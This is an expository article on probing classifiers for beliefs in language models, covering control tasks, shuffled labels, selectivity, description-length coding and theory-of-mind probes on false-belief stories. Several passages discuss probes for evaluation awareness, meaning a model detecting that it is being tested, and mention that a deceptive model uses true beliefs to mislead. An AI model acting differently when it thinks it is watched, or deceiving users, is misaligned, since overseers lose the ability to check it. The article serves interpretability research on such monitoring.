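# Control tasks and prompt sensitivity in probes for beliefs in language models

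## What is a belief probe, and what else could it be reading?

A belief probe is a small classifier for telling what a large language model takes to be true. Researchers train it on the numbers that the model's dozens of layers produce each time the model predicts the next word. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record these numbers.

Probes were used to study grammar before they were used to study beliefs. In the mid-2010s, computational linguists began training classifiers on the internal states of neural networks to find out whether those states carried information about grammar. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this work. The interest in belief is largely practical. A model's words are a poor guide to what it has internally marked as true if it is prompted to lie, or if its developers have trained it to deny knowing how people make explosives. Asking a model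 a question can also influence the answer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking a model "Does this look like a test?" gives it a strong hint that it does.

### How researchers build one

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Researchers often use the activation at the last token because the model predicts the next token from that position and must already have gathered the information for that prediction there.

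Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, give a recent and fairly typical recipe. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Is it true that humans can get bruises?", and ran each one through the model. At every layer they stored the residual-stream activation at the final token. They then set aside a fifth of the questions and fitted a logistic regression on the rest, leaving the model itself untouched. The probe's output is

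p = σ(α + β · a), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where a is the activation, β holds one weight for each of its entries, α is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing α and β so that p comes out close to 1 for the "yes" questions and close to 0 for the "no" questions. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit from leaning too hard on quirks of the training set.

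Suppose activations had only two entries, and the training set only four statements. "Rome is in Italy" gives (2, 1) and "Iron is a metal" gives (1.5, 0.5). The false statements "Rome is in Peru" and "Iron is a gas" give (0, 1) and (0.5, 1.5). A lightly penalised logistic regression on these invented points returns, in round numbers, β = (2, −1) and α = −1. It gets all four right, with p between 0.82 and 0.88 for the true statements and between 0.12 and 0.18 for the false ones. New statements are harder:

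| Held-out statement | Activation | α + β · a | p | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt dissolves in water | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 | true |
| Whales are mammals | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 | true |
| Whales are insects | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | false |
| Oil sinks in water | (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.55 | false |

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the right side of a cut-off, here p = 0.5. The probe gets two out of four right, no better than chance. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The probe correctly ranks three of the table's four pairs of a true and a false statement, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. Four statements are far too few for either number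 to mean much. But researchers report scores only on held-out texts because accuracy can drop on new material, as it does here, from 100% in training to 50%.

Held-out scores can still be inflated if the same data is used to choose the layer. An 80-layer model allows 80 probes, one per layer, and the best of them will score well partly by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer within the training data and using the evaluation set only once, at the end. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by AUROC on the same prompts for which they reported an AUROC of 0.816. That figure is therefore biased upward, though probably not by enough to explain the gap between it and the 0.517 that random directions scored at the same layer. Kaiser and Enderby also kept the layer that did best on their held-out fifth of the data, but this matters less because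 the questions they cared about were outside that set.

One alternative to logistic regression is the mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average activation of the false examples from the average of the true ones and uses the resulting direction. The argument for it is that logistic regression picks the direction that best separates the training examples, and that direction may tilt towards a confounding feature. Logistic regression is still usually the most accurate. It clearly was in Kaiser and Enderby's study. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four probe types on true and false statements, and logistic regression tied for first with another linear method, while small neural networks did worse. In both studies, accuracy tended to peak in the middle layers.

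### Three things that go by the name of belief

Papers on belief probes use the word for at least three different things.

One kind of belief probe, the truth probe, targets the model's own stance on whether a statement is true. A typical statement is "The city of Istanbul is not in Ghana."

A belief probe could also be reading the model's record of what a character thinks. In "Maya thinks her keys are in the drawer, but her brother has moved them to the shelf", Maya's belief is false, and a competent reader keeps track of both her belief and where the keys really are. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) fits separate probes for the protagonist's belief and the oracle belief, which is what an all-knowing reader of the story would believe.

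The last sense is the model's stance on its own situation, most often on whether it is being tested, as in "This prompt comes from a benchmark and not from a user." Nguyen and colleagues built their probe from pairs of prompts that ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no". The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a layer with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model it covers. Kaiser and Enderby's study involves two of these senses. They trained truth probes on ordinary questions and applied them to questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" The models denied being sentient, and the probes gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

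In all three cases, the training label normally records a fact about the text (whether the statement is true, what the character has seen, or where the prompt came from). Nobody has an independent list of what the model believes. Kaiser and Enderby partly addressed this problem by dropping questions on which the model gave the correct answer less than half the probability. They also added copies with an instruction to answer always "yes" or always "no", so that the probe could not succeed simply by predicting the model's next word. Even so, we still need an argument that a direction separating true from false statements represents what the model believes.

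### When an internal state would count as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the most developed version of that argument. It proposes four standards, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree, and sets no threshold for passing any of them.

To meet the accuracy criterion, the decoded values must be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts in a similar way, by assuming that the speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaving harder subjects for later.

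High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Researchers can only train and score a probe on settled, unambiguous claims, and for such claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, or believed by most Westerners. A probe for any of these properties would score the same. Herrmann and Levinstein had already seen a case of this kind, in which a published truth probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when they added negated sentences.

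Coherence requires a probe to give a paraphrase the same value as the original, to give a statement and its negation opposite values, and to extend to compounds such as "A and B". This can be checked without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. For the same reason, coherence alone is too weak a test. The statements that are true in some other possible world are as consistent as those true in ours, so a probe that tracked truth in that world would pass. Current models also don't meet the standard exactly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence of the formal kind it tests for, and treats probe probabilities as estimates of how far the model's representations support a claim, not as direct readings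 of its confidence.

Uniformity requires that the same decoding work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. A representation fails this standard if the direction flips from one subject to another. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the motive is pragmatic. People want to use probes where they have no labels, and a probe trained on labeled subjects can be carried over only if the representation is uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein also concede that there is some weak evidence against uniformity, since earlier work had found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities.

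The use requirement is that the model draws on the state to produce its output. In their example, a model advises someone who is about to walk out into the rain. If an experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the advice should get worse. The model might, for example, recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. The test is harder than it looks because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on other factors, such as the model's goals. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but uses them to mislead.

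A high probe score helps least in showing use, meaning that the model relies on the information the probe reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Test awareness may be an example. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports probe AUROCs of up to 0.86, yet adding the matching direction to the activations at a single layer moved the behavioural measure by at most 0.017 in three model families. The model may still use the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere, but nobody has yet shown it using the direction the probe found. Kaiser and Enderby consider the use standard met in their own study, partly because their logistic probe stays stable when the model is told to lie. That seems generous. The stability usefully shows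 that the probe tracks something other than the next word, but they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed accordingly.

Some philosophers would consider it beside the point to look for beliefs inside a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts representationalism, which holds that believing something requires an internal representation that plays the right role, with dispositionalism, which holds that the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is what matters. It gives the example of an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he has beliefs about filing deadlines, even if we know nothing about what is inside his head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They look inside language models because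 they think the models' behaviour provides too little evidence, while their internals can be inspected.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that premise. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, the number predicted the remaining answers with ranking scores (a generalisation of AUROC) between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models did much worse. The settings are narrow, with only yes-or-no uncertainties, but on a dispositional view the results are evidence of belief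 that no probe result could overturn.

### Four other reasons for a high score

At least four things other than belief could explain a probe's high score: the probe's capacity, surface cues in the text, a property correlated with the label, and the researcher's choice of prompt.

When activations have more entries than there are training texts, even a linear probe has the capacity to fit almost any labels, including random ones. Testing on held-out texts reveals much of this overfitting, but can miss it when those texts share words with the training set. For example, a flexible probe might memorise that training sentences containing "Rome" were mostly true, and then score well on new sentences about Rome. Belinkov describes the usual check, which is to train the probe on a control task with random labels. Non-linear probes tend to do worse on this check than linear ones because they fit the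 random labels more easily.

Surface cues are features of the wording or layout that predict the label. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, a classifier using only the words of Gemma's responses scored within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues from experiments with linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model that layout can also predict the label for test awareness, because benchmark questions tend to share a recognizable format. Truth probes seem less exposed to surface cues, since wording alone predicts the label at close to chance on most truth datasets, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026).

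A correlated property is something the model may represent that is not the belief in question. If every true statement in a dataset is also widely repeated, a probe for familiarity will look like a probe for truth. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows this effect in a controlled experiment with a network trained not to use a certain concept. A probe for that concept scored about 50% when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, and its accuracy rose as the experimenters increased the correlation between the two.

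A probe's accuracy can depend on the prompt even when the text's content stays the same. A probe for Maya's belief might do well when the story ends with "Where will Maya look?" and badly when it ends with "Maya will look in the", although her belief has not changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of this kind, in which the decoded view of the all-knowing reader stays fairly stable across prompts, while the decoded beliefs of other people shift with variations that should make no difference.

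## What does a control task with random labels rule out?

The best-known control for a probe's capacity comes from research on grammar. A probe that correctly tags words as nouns or verbs may detect grammar in the activations, or it may have just learned to tag from its training labels. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe on a second, meaningless task.

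### One fixed random label per word

Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which each word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, picking common tags more often than rare ones to keep the overall mix realistic. They then relabelled every sentence in the training and test data with these tags. If they drew the past-tense verb tag for "dog", they labelled every "dog" in the collection as a past-tense verb. They then trained a new probe of the same design on the same activations and scored it on held-out sentences.

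No language model can have picked up these labels from its training text, because Hewitt and Liang invented them. A probe can still learn them, since most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. If the probe can work out from an activation which word it belongs to, it can return the tag it memorised for that word. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. The measure they propose is

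selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They report these percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from an older kind of network that reads text word by word:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
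| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network learns the meaningless task almost as well as the real one, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real task. Memorised words could account for much of that score, though the network may still have used ELMo's grammar. Cutting the network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its real accuracy by only a tenth of a point and raised selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

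Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a shortcut to its tag.

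### Shuffling the labels example by example

Some later studies cite Hewitt and Liang but use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across individual examples. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained a small neural network on a language model's representations of two country names to predict whether the countries share a border. They repeated the training ten times with randomly shuffled labels. Across six language models, accuracy was 81% to 87% with the real labels and 49% to 52% with the shuffled ones. They report the difference, between 0.30 and 0.37, as selectivity. Some research on probes for characters' beliefs also uses shuffled labels as a control.

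The result near 50% was guaranteed in advance. Let ŷ be the probe's answer for a held-out example and y′ the example's shuffled label. Shuffling assigns y′ without regard to the example's activation or to the training data, and ŷ depends only on those two things, so ŷ and y′ are independent. If a share π of the labels is "true" and the probe answers "true" on a share q of the examples, its expected accuracy is

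P(ŷ = y′) = qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π).

When half the labels are "true", this equals 1/2 for every value of q. The probe's capacity doesn't enter into it. A huge network may fit the shuffled training labels perfectly and will still score 50% on held-out examples. Its expected AUROC is also 0.5, even with unbalanced labels, because the shuffle alone decided which examples count as positive. (Dealing a fixed pool of labels across both sets creates a slight dependence, since extra "true" labels in training leave fewer for the test, but this becomes negligible in large datasets.)

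So on balanced data, selectivity against shuffled labels is just accuracy minus 50 points. It can't distinguish a linear probe from a neural network that memorises everything, which Hewitt and Liang designed their control to do. Their version works because "dog" has the same random tag in the held-out data as in the training data. They contrast this design with earlier experiments that gave each example its own random label to test how much noise a neural network can fit. Those experiments also measure capacity, but they use accuracy on the training data.

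Shuffling also removes the effect of surface cues. If y′ is independent of the whole example, it is independent of every feature of the example, including its length, layout and words. A probe that relies on a surface cue therefore falls to chance on the shuffled labels, just as a probe that reads truth would, even if the cue predicted the real labels perfectly.

### A probe that reads only the word "not"

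Suppose a probe answers "false" whenever a sentence contains the word "not", and "true" otherwise. Here are eight held-out statements:

| Statement | Real label | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | true |
| Snow is cold | true | true |
| Gold is a metal | true | true |
| Spiders are not insects | true | false |
| Paris is not in France | false | false |
| Snow is not cold | false | false |
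| Gold is not a metal | false | false |
| Spiders are insects | false | true |

The probe gets six out of eight statements right, or 75%. If we shuffle the four "true" and four "false" labels across all eight statements, and k of the "true" labels land on the four statements without "not", the probe gets 2k right. On average k is 2, so the probe averages four out of eight, or 50%. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels doesn't change this average. It might learn the opposite rule and get 8 − 2k right, but that also averages four.

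The probe's selectivity is therefore 25 points. A researcher could truthfully report that it beat a random-label control, although it uses no information about Paris, snow or spiders. A probe that tracked truth with 75% accuracy would have the same selectivity. To tell the two probes apart, the researcher would need another comparison, such as a classifier that takes only the words as input.

### What shuffled labels are good for

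Shuffling is still worth doing, because it shows what score the same procedure produces when there is nothing to find.

If 90% of the statements in a dataset are false, a probe that always answers "false" is right 90% of the time. It also scores 90% on shuffled labels (π = 0.1 and q = 0 in the formula above). An accuracy of 91% on the real labels is only one percentage point above that control score.

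Repeated shuffles also show how much scores vary by chance. There are 70 ways to assign the labels in the example above, and the "not" probe gets at least six answers right in 17 of them, so a score of 75% or more on eight statements would come up by chance about a quarter of the time. On 800 statements, it would almost never happen. Statisticians call this a permutation test, and it normally uses hundreds or thousands of shuffles.

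A control task with random labels can also reveal some forms of leakage between training and test data. If a bug puts test examples into the training set along with their labels, a flexible probe will score well above chance even on shuffled labels. Choosing the best layer on the test set also raises accuracy on shuffled labels above chance, provided the researcher repeats the choice after each shuffle. With 100 balanced test statements and 80 layers, the best of 80 unrelated probes would reach about 62% accuracy on meaningless labels. The real figure would be somewhat lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

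If the same sentence occurs in both the training and test sets and each copy gets its own random label, memorising the training copy won't raise the control score above chance. To detect memorisation, the researcher has to draw one label per distinct sentence and give it to every copy. A memorising probe then gets all the duplicates right and about half of the rest, so if a fifth of the test sentences are duplicates, it will score about 60%. Hewitt and Liang construct their control task the same way, but with words instead of sentences.

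### Is a powerful probe a problem at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. In their view, probing is an attempt to measure how much information the activations R carry about a property T, such as a word's part of speech. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

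where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. A probe's average prediction loss, measured in the same units, can never be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. A weak probe can only underestimate what is there. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy, since the probe can only learn the task if the activations carry the information.

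Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. The best solution to it is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are poor at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. The task also gives each word only one tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

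They accept an awkward consequence of their argument. As long as different sentences produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about English and nothing about the model. The interesting question is how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction precisely.

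They propose comparing the activations with a version that contains less information, such as one that keeps each word's identity but drops its context. In their experiments, BERT, an early transformer, gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9% in each. In several languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory, so imperfect probes and limited data must be distorting the estimates. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the disagreement by arguing that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of controlling a probe.

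The objection seems right about information but wrong about what researchers should want from belief probes. With enough training data, a probe could in principle learn geography and work out from the sentence alone whether Istanbul is in Ghana. Its success would then not be evidence of what the model believes. In practice, this danger is smaller for truth probes than for part-of-speech probes if the held-out statements concern new places and facts. Training labels for "dog" help a great deal with the next "dog", but labels about Rome don't reveal where Istanbul is.

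### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

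In the version called online coding, Alice sends a first block of labels without any predictions. She and Bob then each train an identical probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to the last, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1)),

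where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 true-or-false labels. If a probe needs 100 examples before it can predict the rest with 90% confidence, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it needs 500 examples, the total is about 576 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control on ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on context. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so selectivity was negative. This makes sense because each word's random tag is fixed and can be predicted from a fixed vector, while real tags depend partly on the sentence. The online code was much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs,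 accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, and the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Researchers still use online coding. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores probes with it, updating each probe after every ten examples. The method is probably the best answer to the worry about capacity, because researchers no longer have to decide how powerful a probe may be. But it doesn't help with surface cues. The rule "false if the sentence contains 'not'" is very easy to learn, so a dataset where that rule predicts the labels would produce a short code.

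### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the language model with a network that has the same architecture and random weights. A probe's score on this network shows how well the probe can do without anything the language model learned in training.

Probes on networks with random weights often score surprisingly high. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, though the online code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network, close to the 96.6% it reached on ELMo's second layer. Random weights scramble the information about which words are present but don't erase it, so a probe can still recover it.

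An untrained network is a better baseline for belief probes than random labels for each word, because a statement's truth belongs to the whole sentence. Aduah and Meyer (2025) had the same problem in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. They built a control task for parts of speech in six African languages, but judged that it didn't apply to classifying news articles by topic, so they compared those probes with an untrained network instead. For Luganda, probes on some layers of the trained models did worse than those on the untrained one. An untrained network would also give some warning about the "not" probe, because it passes the word on, so a probe could detect the word there and score almost as well as on the trained model.

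The two kinds of control can disagree. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, let GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, do the tagging itself. They left its weights alone and trained only a prefix, a series of 200 vectors placed before the input to steer the model towards the right tag. They then gave each word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang had, and tried the task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and with random ones:

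| Probe | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Always choosing the most common tag would score 6.58%. With random GPT-2 weights, accuracy on the control task dropped for all three methods and almost vanished for the prefix. The weights should have made no difference if it were strictly true that only the probe itself can learn a control task, as Hewitt and Liang had written. The prefix was the worst of the three probes by selectivity, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for logistic regression, but the best by the untrained-network test on the real tags, where it barely beat always choosing the most common tag when GPT-2's weights were random.

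The prefix is an unusual case because its trained vectors work through GPT-2's own layers. But the neural network and the logistic regression are ordinary probes, and their scores fell too. The random tags are new to the model, but the probe still needs the model's activations to identify each word. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that the activations make words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already depended on this second effect, so the result corrects their wording more than their method. But it also means that selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

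### Shuffling while keeping a suspected cue

We learn more from shuffling the labels if we preserve their relationship to the suspected cue. Among the eight statements above, three of the four with "not" are false and three of the four without it are true. If we shuffle labels only within each group, those proportions stay the same, so the "not" probe still gets six out of eight right and its selectivity falls from 25 points to zero. A probe that scored higher on the real labels than on these would have to be using something besides "not".

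Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied this idea to a probe of a model's reasoning. They had two small models solve problems by chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before answering. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this from the copied activation alone. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe's AUROC on held-out questions was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

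Position was the obvious confound, because activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls. One gives every activation at a given position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of "dog" the same tag, and measures how well a probe can identify positions. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. A probe can beat chance on the shuffled labels only by using those rates.

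| Model | AUROC on real labels | Selectivity, one random label per position | Selectivity, shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Shuffling labels within each position tests the confound most directly. Probes trained on these labels reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the original scores. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 25 tasks in both models, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the original probe was barely better than guessing.

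Question difficulty could still account for part of the result. Shuffling labels within a position moves them between questions, so it also breaks any link between a question's label and its difficulty. If the activations contain information about difficulty, a probe could use it to predict success and still show high within-position selectivity. Testing on held-out questions doesn't remove this confound, because easy questions may resemble one another. Shuffling labels within each question would test for it, because each question would keep its own success rate.

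## Do language models represent what a character believes?

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether young children understand that other people can be wrong. Something changes while the main character isn't looking, and the child has to predict what the character will do next. Researchers give language models the same kind of story because it separates what is true from what the character thinks is true.

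### One statement, two labels

Much of the research on character beliefs uses BigToM, a set of short stories that Gandhi and colleagues released in 2023. They had GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates. In one story Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. One version ends with Noor seeing the swap, the other with her not seeing it. To build examples for a probe, researchers follow each version with a statement about the pitcher and give that statement two labels:

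| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Label for Noor | Label for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | false | true |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | true | false |

The oracle label doesn't depend on what Noor sees. It is "true" for almond milk and "false" for oat milk in both versions, so a probe can predict it correctly without any information about Noor.

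The character label is harder to predict from simple word cues than the oracle label, so such cues are a much smaller worry here. Let s be 1 if Noor sees the swap and 0 if she doesn't, and let a be 1 if the statement mentions almond milk and 0 if it mentions oat milk. The character label is "true" when s = a. Knowing only s or only a doesn't help, because each value occurs once with "true" and once with "false". A logistic regression that can only add up separate evidence from s and a has a best fit of p = 0.5 for all four rows. To do better, it needs activations in which the model has already combined the two facts.

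### Probes on single attention heads

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran the first of these experiments in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They gave two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, a story and a statement, with no question or instruction. They then recorded the output of every attention head at the final token. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between token positions, and each layer of Mistral has 32 of them. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on each head for each label, plus a probe that predicted both labels at once.

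They repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for the best head in Mistral:

| Label | Guessing | All stories | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Character | 50 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 76.2 |
| Both at once | 25 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 75.3 |

Many heads predicted the oracle label well. Most heads did no better than guessing on the character label, and those that predicted it well were concentrated in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues mention heads with over 80% accuracy on the character label, but no head's average over the 100 splits was that high. With about a thousand heads, the best score on any single split will be partly due to luck.

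The last two columns are the best evidence in the study. If a head carried only the oracle label, a probe using it to predict the character label would score 100% when the character sees the change and 0% when she doesn't. A probe that got three of Noor's four rows right would score 100% on one version and 50% on the other. The actual scores of 80.7% and 76.2% fit neither pattern, so the best heads probably combine what happened with what the character saw.

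Zhu and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They steered Mistral's 16 best heads along various directions and asked it what the characters believed. Without steering, Mistral was right about 95% of characters who saw the change and 33% of those who didn't. Steering along the character probe's direction had almost no effect (96% and 30%). The only large effect came from the combined probe's direction for "true for the character and false for the oracle". It raised accuracy on characters who missed the change to 66% but lowered accuracy on those who saw it to 85%. Mistral got both versions right for 58% of stories, up from 31%.

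The same method helped DeepSeek much less. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change but fell from 73% to 63% when she saw it, and the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The method seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to give the answer that describes the situation before the change.

*Agentic Large Language Models* takes these experiments to mean that the models can appreciate that a character believes something the models do not. That conclusion seems too strong when the best of a thousand heads reached 78% accuracy. It also treats the oracle label as the model's own belief, which needs a separate argument. Zhu and colleagues tested only two models of the same size with one prompt format, and they didn't run a control task for their probes or train a classifier on the words alone.

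### Models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to twelve models. Six came from Llama-2, Meta's family of open models, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size included a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model, trained further on instructions and human feedback. The other six were Pythia models, whose training data is public. Five of these were base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth was an instruction-trained version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. At every layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the residual stream at the final token.

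Accuracy on the oracle label quickly approached 100% in all the models, and even the 70-million-parameter Pythia reached 95%. Accuracy on the character label was lower and depended much more on the model. Llama-2-13B reached about 80% and Pythia-12B about 60%. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that training data explains the gap between the two families, since Llama-2 had nearly seven times as much.

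Chat training helped most in the smaller models. Bortoletto and colleagues report gains of up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B. Comparing each model's best layer gives smaller gains for Llama-2, of 20.0 points for the 7B model, 11.2 for the 13B and 5.0 for the 70B. The 29-point figure presumably comes from comparing the base and chat versions at a single layer. The best-layer comparison is better for judging what the models represent, because chat training could move information to another layer without adding any.

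Bortoletto and colleagues also fitted curves relating accuracy to model size. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of size for the Llama-2 base models (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit) and linearly with size for the chat models (R² = 1.0). But each curve has two free parameters and is fitted to only three points, so a close fit means little. The Pythia fit (R² = 0.96) is somewhat more informative because it uses five models.

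These models are all old. Llama-2 and Pythia date from 2023, and even then larger models answered BigToM's questions much better. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 got both versions right for 97% of the stories, and Mistral did for 31%. Accuracy on the character label rose with size and with chat training, so a current model might do considerably better than any of the twelve, but neither team tested one.

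### Accuracy far below chance

In the early layers, probes for the character label did worse than guessing in all twelve models. In the plot of each model's best layer, accuracy for the base Pythia models ranges from about 20% to about 60%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting. They report that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and raised every accuracy below 50% to 50% in their code. Bortoletto and colleagues left the low scores in, which is more useful to readers.

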